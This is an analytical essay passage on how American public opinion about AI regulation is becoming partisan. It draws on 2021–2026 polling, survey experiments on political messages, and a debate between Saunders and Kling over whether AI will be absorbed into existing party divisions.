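When Republican leaders split, the gap between attentive Democrats and attentive Republicans falls from 60 points to 30, and majorities of both groups favor regulation. Attentive Republicans then have three reasons to support it and two to oppose it, and all but one of the five come from their own side. Their answers should therefore change easily with the wording of a question or the latest news. Inattentive voters don't divide by party whether Republican leaders split or not.

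The numbers are invented, but the second row resembles the polls on AI regulation from autumn 2026. Attentive Republicans could hear Trump and David Sacks arguing for fewer rules while Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis argued for more. If Republican leaders united behind Trump, the model predicts the gap would widen first among the most attentive Republicans.

Zaller later concluded that he had overstated leaders' influence. Saunders, who has studied party realignment since the 1990s, also thinks that accounts of this kind leave out half the process. In a well-known history of how race became a partisan issue, leaders took positions after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and his coauthor Alan Abramowitz argued that voters also join the party that already fits their views once its leaders have made the choice clear. If voters follow their leaders, Republicans who worry about AI should gradually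 worry less, but if voters choose the party that fits their views, these Republicans should keep worrying and some should eventually leave the party. Both processes widen the gap between the parties, so polling different people each year can't distinguish them.

### What has changed since 2021

Pew's surveys give the clearest view of change over time. The first three rows below come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and the rest from *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Each party includes independents who lean toward it. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate, based on *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (Tech Brew, 2025), which reported that Republicans were then about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned. A minus sign means more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

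| Answer | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 31% | About 46% | About −15 |
| | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
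| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

On all three questions, Democrats have become more wary of AI relative to Republicans. Republicans used to be more concerned about AI in general, but that gap has closed. A gap has opened on the question about companies, with Democrats now more wary. The gap on the question about the government has reversed, so Democrats are now more wary there too.

Concern rose by similar amounts in both parties between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president and ChatGPT was new. After that, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats slightly more so. This split doesn't show in the national level of concern, which was 52 percent in 2023, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

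The reversal on government regulation coincided with the change of president and happened quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The wording differed from the question in the table, but people had had only two months to judge the new administration's AI policy. Anderson and Bishop also report that 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans. People seem to have answered partly according to how they felt about whoever was in charge.

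The question about companies is a better test of whether AI itself is becoming partisan, because an election doesn't change who runs OpenAI or Google. On that question the parties moved apart by 13 points, less than half of the 29-point swing on the government. Trump may explain part of this smaller change too, since several technology executives had become his visible allies. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the gap on government regulation should reverse again, but the gap on companies should last if Democrats have come to distrust the industry regardless of its ties to Trump.

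Other polls also show that Republicans have warmed to AI more than Democrats have. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 and have since diverged. This comparison is stronger evidence than the Harris poll, because people are poor judges of how their opinions have changed. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured his supporters, but notes that Democrats are also younger on average and that young people worry about entry-level jobs.

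By September 2026, Democrats seemed more alarmed about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found a partisan gap close to this 24-point one that month when it asked whether AI was developing too fast. Pew had found no gap in concern the year before, but "very serious" is a stronger answer than Pew's "more concerned than excited", so comparing the two polls may exaggerate the change.

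There is much less sign of growing division over whether to regulate AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a late-2025 poll in which 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict regulation. That 12-point gap is only slightly smaller than those in polls from the autumn of 2026. Party had no significant effect in the 2025 poll after controlling for ideology, income, education and other characteristics. There could still have been partisan sorting, because ideology and party overlap so heavily that controlling for one removes much of the effect of the other.

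Republicans also kept supporting regulation after their leaders came out against it. In August 2025, soon after the White House published a plan that opposed regulating AI, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that majorities of both parties favored five regulatory proposals. Respondents favored them even after finding the argument that regulation might harm innovation fairly convincing. The following spring, the Annenberg survey found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to say that government had done too little, even though this meant Republicans were criticizing their own president's administration. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, the party gap on almost every other issue was 65 to 76 points.

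Republicans have therefore moved only partly toward Trump's view. They have more confidence than before in the government and in AI companies, and are less alarmed than Democrats, but most still want more rules. Leaders who oppose regulation started from a difficult position. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) includes a group of 1,477 people who, on average, liked Republicans and disliked Democrats. About 41 percent of them agreed that the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and be temporarily banned.

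Polls could also show whether Republicans changed their minds or whether different people now call themselves Republicans. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could compare the same people's answers under Biden and Trump. If most of the change came from people who had switched parties, Saunders' account would fit better than Zaller's.

### Experiments with political messages

Only an experiment can show that a leader's position causes people to change their opinions. To test this directly for AI, researchers would describe a policy, tell a random part of the sample that Trump or the Democrats supported it, and compare the answers. Such experiments are common on other issues but scarce on AI policy, and the closest large one used a fictional politician.

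For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read no statement, and the rest read one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Respondents who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they had all, in Zaller's terms, received it.

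Among people who read no statement, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses among their reasons. These effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and right, or among the three countries.

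The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement increased concern about jobs mostly among those who had been optimistic. Both groups moved toward a message that conflicted with what they already thought. This need not contradict Zaller's model, in which people resist a message when they recognize that it conflicts with their values or party. The statements came from a made-up politician, so people had little basis for recognizing such a conflict. People who already mentioned job losses also had less room to change.

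About two months later, Battiston and colleagues reinterviewed 2,991 of the participants and found that the groups no longer differed. The statements had probably changed what people were thinking about at the time rather than what they believed. A real campaign repeats its message for months, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of sustained advertising.

The experiment also measured whether people would act, by letting them support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points, and people who were still willing were more likely to choose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues concluded that talking about AI makes people less divided, and that this helps explain why parties had avoided the subject. However, only about 3 percent of the sample actually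 signed a petition, and Democrats were no longer avoiding the subject by 2026, when they advertised heavily against data centers.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked people whether they agreed with real leaders' statements, without naming the leaders. Their organization, the Institute for Family Studies, is a conservative group that opposes federal preemption. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in six states. Forty-four percent of voters agreed with a passage in which Hawley said that AI works against "the working man", and 35 percent agreed with one in which Sacks called for cutting red tape so that American companies could win. Thirty-two percent agreed with Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed.

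When respondents weren't told who was speaking, the populist Republican argument was more popular than the accelerationist ones. The passages covered different subjects, so the survey compares particular arguments rather than the two camps. It also doesn't show how respondents would react if they knew the speaker. About 44 percent neither agreed nor disagreed with Sacks, and 37 percent took no side on Andreessen's claim. Those people might be the easiest to sway with a familiar name. Naming the speaker for a random half of the sample would provide the missing experiment.

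Evidence from other subjects suggests that knowing who supports a position on AI would affect public opinion. The best analogies are trade and nanotechnology. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which parties supported an imaginary free trade agreement. People supported it significantly less if their own party opposed it or the other party favored it. Trade is an old issue on which many people already have loyalties, so a party cue about AI might have a smaller effect. It might also have a larger one, because people have fewer opinions of their own about AI to fall back on. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, which few Americans then knew much about. People with opposite cultural values had similar views of it until they read a short, balanced description of its risks and benefits, after which their views diverged, even though the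 description named no party. The result is a reason not to assume that the public will stay united on AI once it learns more.

Partisan cues affect how people respond to AI products. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had first read a warning that it was politically biased. This shows that people can come to see an AI system as politically aligned with the other side, but not that they would change their minds about how to regulate it.

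### Whether attentive people are more divided

Under Zaller's model, if party leaders are shaping opinion on AI, well-informed Democrats and Republicans should differ more than poorly informed ones. Researchers have apparently not tested this directly. The closest evidence is from Battiston and colleagues, who found no significant difference in the effect of the statements they tested between people who knew more and less about AI. But they measured knowledge of how AI works, such as whether people knew that chatbots work by prediction, which only 24 percent did. Zaller's model depends on whether people know the parties' positions on AI, and someone can understand a language model without knowing those positions.

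Comparing polls doesn't settle the matter either. Likely voters follow politics more closely than other adults, so their answers should show wider party gaps. But some of the smallest gaps in the 2026 polls came from surveys of likely voters. Those surveys also asked about the policies on which the parties agree most, so the choice of questions could easily have outweighed any effect of following politics closely.

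Follow-up interviews by Battiston and colleagues provide some evidence on how many people receive political messages about AI. About 40 percent of respondents said they had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation, and 25 percent had looked up a political leader's position. Both figures may be higher than normal because respondents had recently taken a long survey on the subject. But people can also hear a leader's position without looking for it, and far more messages were circulating by 2026.

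Polls in September 2026 also disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI, with Rasmussen Reports finding a significant Democratic lead. Such disagreement would be expected if few people had learned the parties' positions, but differences between the polls could also explain it.

The simplest test would apply the method Freeder and colleagues used on economic issues. A pollster could ask people to place Trump, congressional Republicans and congressional Democrats on a scale from light to strict AI regulation, then compare the partisan gap in opinion among people who see a difference between the parties with the gap among those who don't. Asking about Trump and congressional Republicans separately would also show how many Republicans have noticed that their leaders disagree.

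### Absorption or a lasting split across parties

In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders and the economist Arnold Kling debate the two main forecasts of how AI will affect party divisions. One is that opposing AI will become one more Democratic position and supporting it one more Republican position. The other is that AI will continue to divide each party internally and may eventually change which groups belong to which party.

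Kling disputed Saunders' claim that AI had split both parties. He argued that AI matters politically to only one large group, the college-educated core of the Democratic Party. Even there, he expected hostility to AI to become part of what he calls the "Omnicause", a bundle of activist positions that already includes opposition to Trump, immigration enforcement and Israel. He predicted that most Republicans would remain indifferent and that pro-AI Democrats would be too weak to stop their party from turning against it. He also predicted that delegates at the 2028 Democratic convention would boo anyone who spoke in favor of AI.

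Kling thinks most people have a social identity first and acquire political opinions along with it. In his explanation, a college degree is central to the identity of many Democrats, and they attack AI because it threatens to make the degree less valuable.

Saunders agrees that ordinary voters' views on AI are coming to follow their existing political loyalties, but says his original claim was about donors, staff and policy experts. As an example of the split among elites, Reid Hoffman and Bernie Sanders are on the same side in elections but far apart on AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether this split could spread to voters. Saunders thinks it might if unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people clearly blamed AI, a threshold he takes from the political economist Andy Hall. He thinks it might also spread through anger over data centers and electricity bills, which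 in his view began mostly in rural and Republican places. In Festus, Missouri, for example, voters removed half the city council over a data center.

Favorability ratings partly support Kling, since Democrats are developing a common position but Republicans are not. Saunders reports that in the spring of 2026 about 20 percent of Democrats viewed AI favorably and 56 percent unfavorably, while Republicans divided evenly, with 33 percent on each side. By late October, Democrats hoped to turn anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential race, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*.

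The theory about college degrees is less convincing. Saunders points out that older Democrats are the most hostile to AI, while younger ones with degrees, whose careers are more exposed, are slightly more favorable. Toscano and Stone found that college-educated voters were less worried than others about losing their jobs to AI in the next two years. Dislike of the industry's best-known Republican allies would be a simpler explanation for the party difference, and Saunders thinks it accounts for some of that difference.

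Climate change is the best precedent for absorption. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. A decade later, the gap exceeded 30 points. Over that decade, Democratic leaders championed the issue, many Republican leaders and their allies in the energy industry came to oppose limits on emissions, and voters repeatedly heard both sides' positions.

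Many Americans have doubted that genetically modified food is safe, but surveys have found little difference between the parties. In 2016 Congress passed, with votes from both parties, a national labeling standard that overrode a stricter Vermont law. Food companies and farm groups opposed consumer campaigners on the issue, but neither party's leaders made it a test of loyalty, so voters who disliked modified food had no party position to follow.

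AI resembles both cases. As with genetically modified food, each party has critics and defenders of the industry, and companies want a national law to override state laws. But AI is more prominent than modified food was, much more money is at stake, and a president has taken a personal position on it. These differences make it harder for party leaders to stay out of the argument.

Research on how partisans polarize also suggests that opinion on AI may be absorbed into existing party divisions. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that Democrats and Republicans have moved apart across whole areas of policy rather than one issue at a time. If voters come to see AI as a question of business regulation, they may adopt the position that goes with their views on other regulation. But if they see it as a question of protecting children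 or local communities, the same process could lead Republicans to favor strict rules. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the parties can move at very different times. On race, Republicans polarized early, while many Democrats stayed neutral or conservative until recently. Democrats may be moving first on AI.

The trends so far are consistent with the public partly adopting party leaders' positions. Party increasingly predicts whom people trust with AI and how alarmed they are, but it is a much weaker predictor of whether they want safety rules. Borwein and colleagues find that people's economic beliefs about AI already tend to differ by party, which suggests that politicians could exploit the difference. Disagreement among Republican leaders is probably the main thing keeping their positions from spreading further, since Republican voters can find a prominent Republican on either side.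 That disagreement could end quickly if the party's 2028 presidential nominee takes a clear position.

Kling's convention test would show little about ordinary Democrats, because delegates are activists. Saunders says he would admit he was wrong if either unemployment rises and people blame AI or the revolt against data centers spreads widely, and voters still don't divide over AI within an election or two. That would mean the split was only ever a dispute among donors. But voters could also divide over AI strictly by party, which would support Kling, so pollsters would have to check whether the new division was between the parties or within them.
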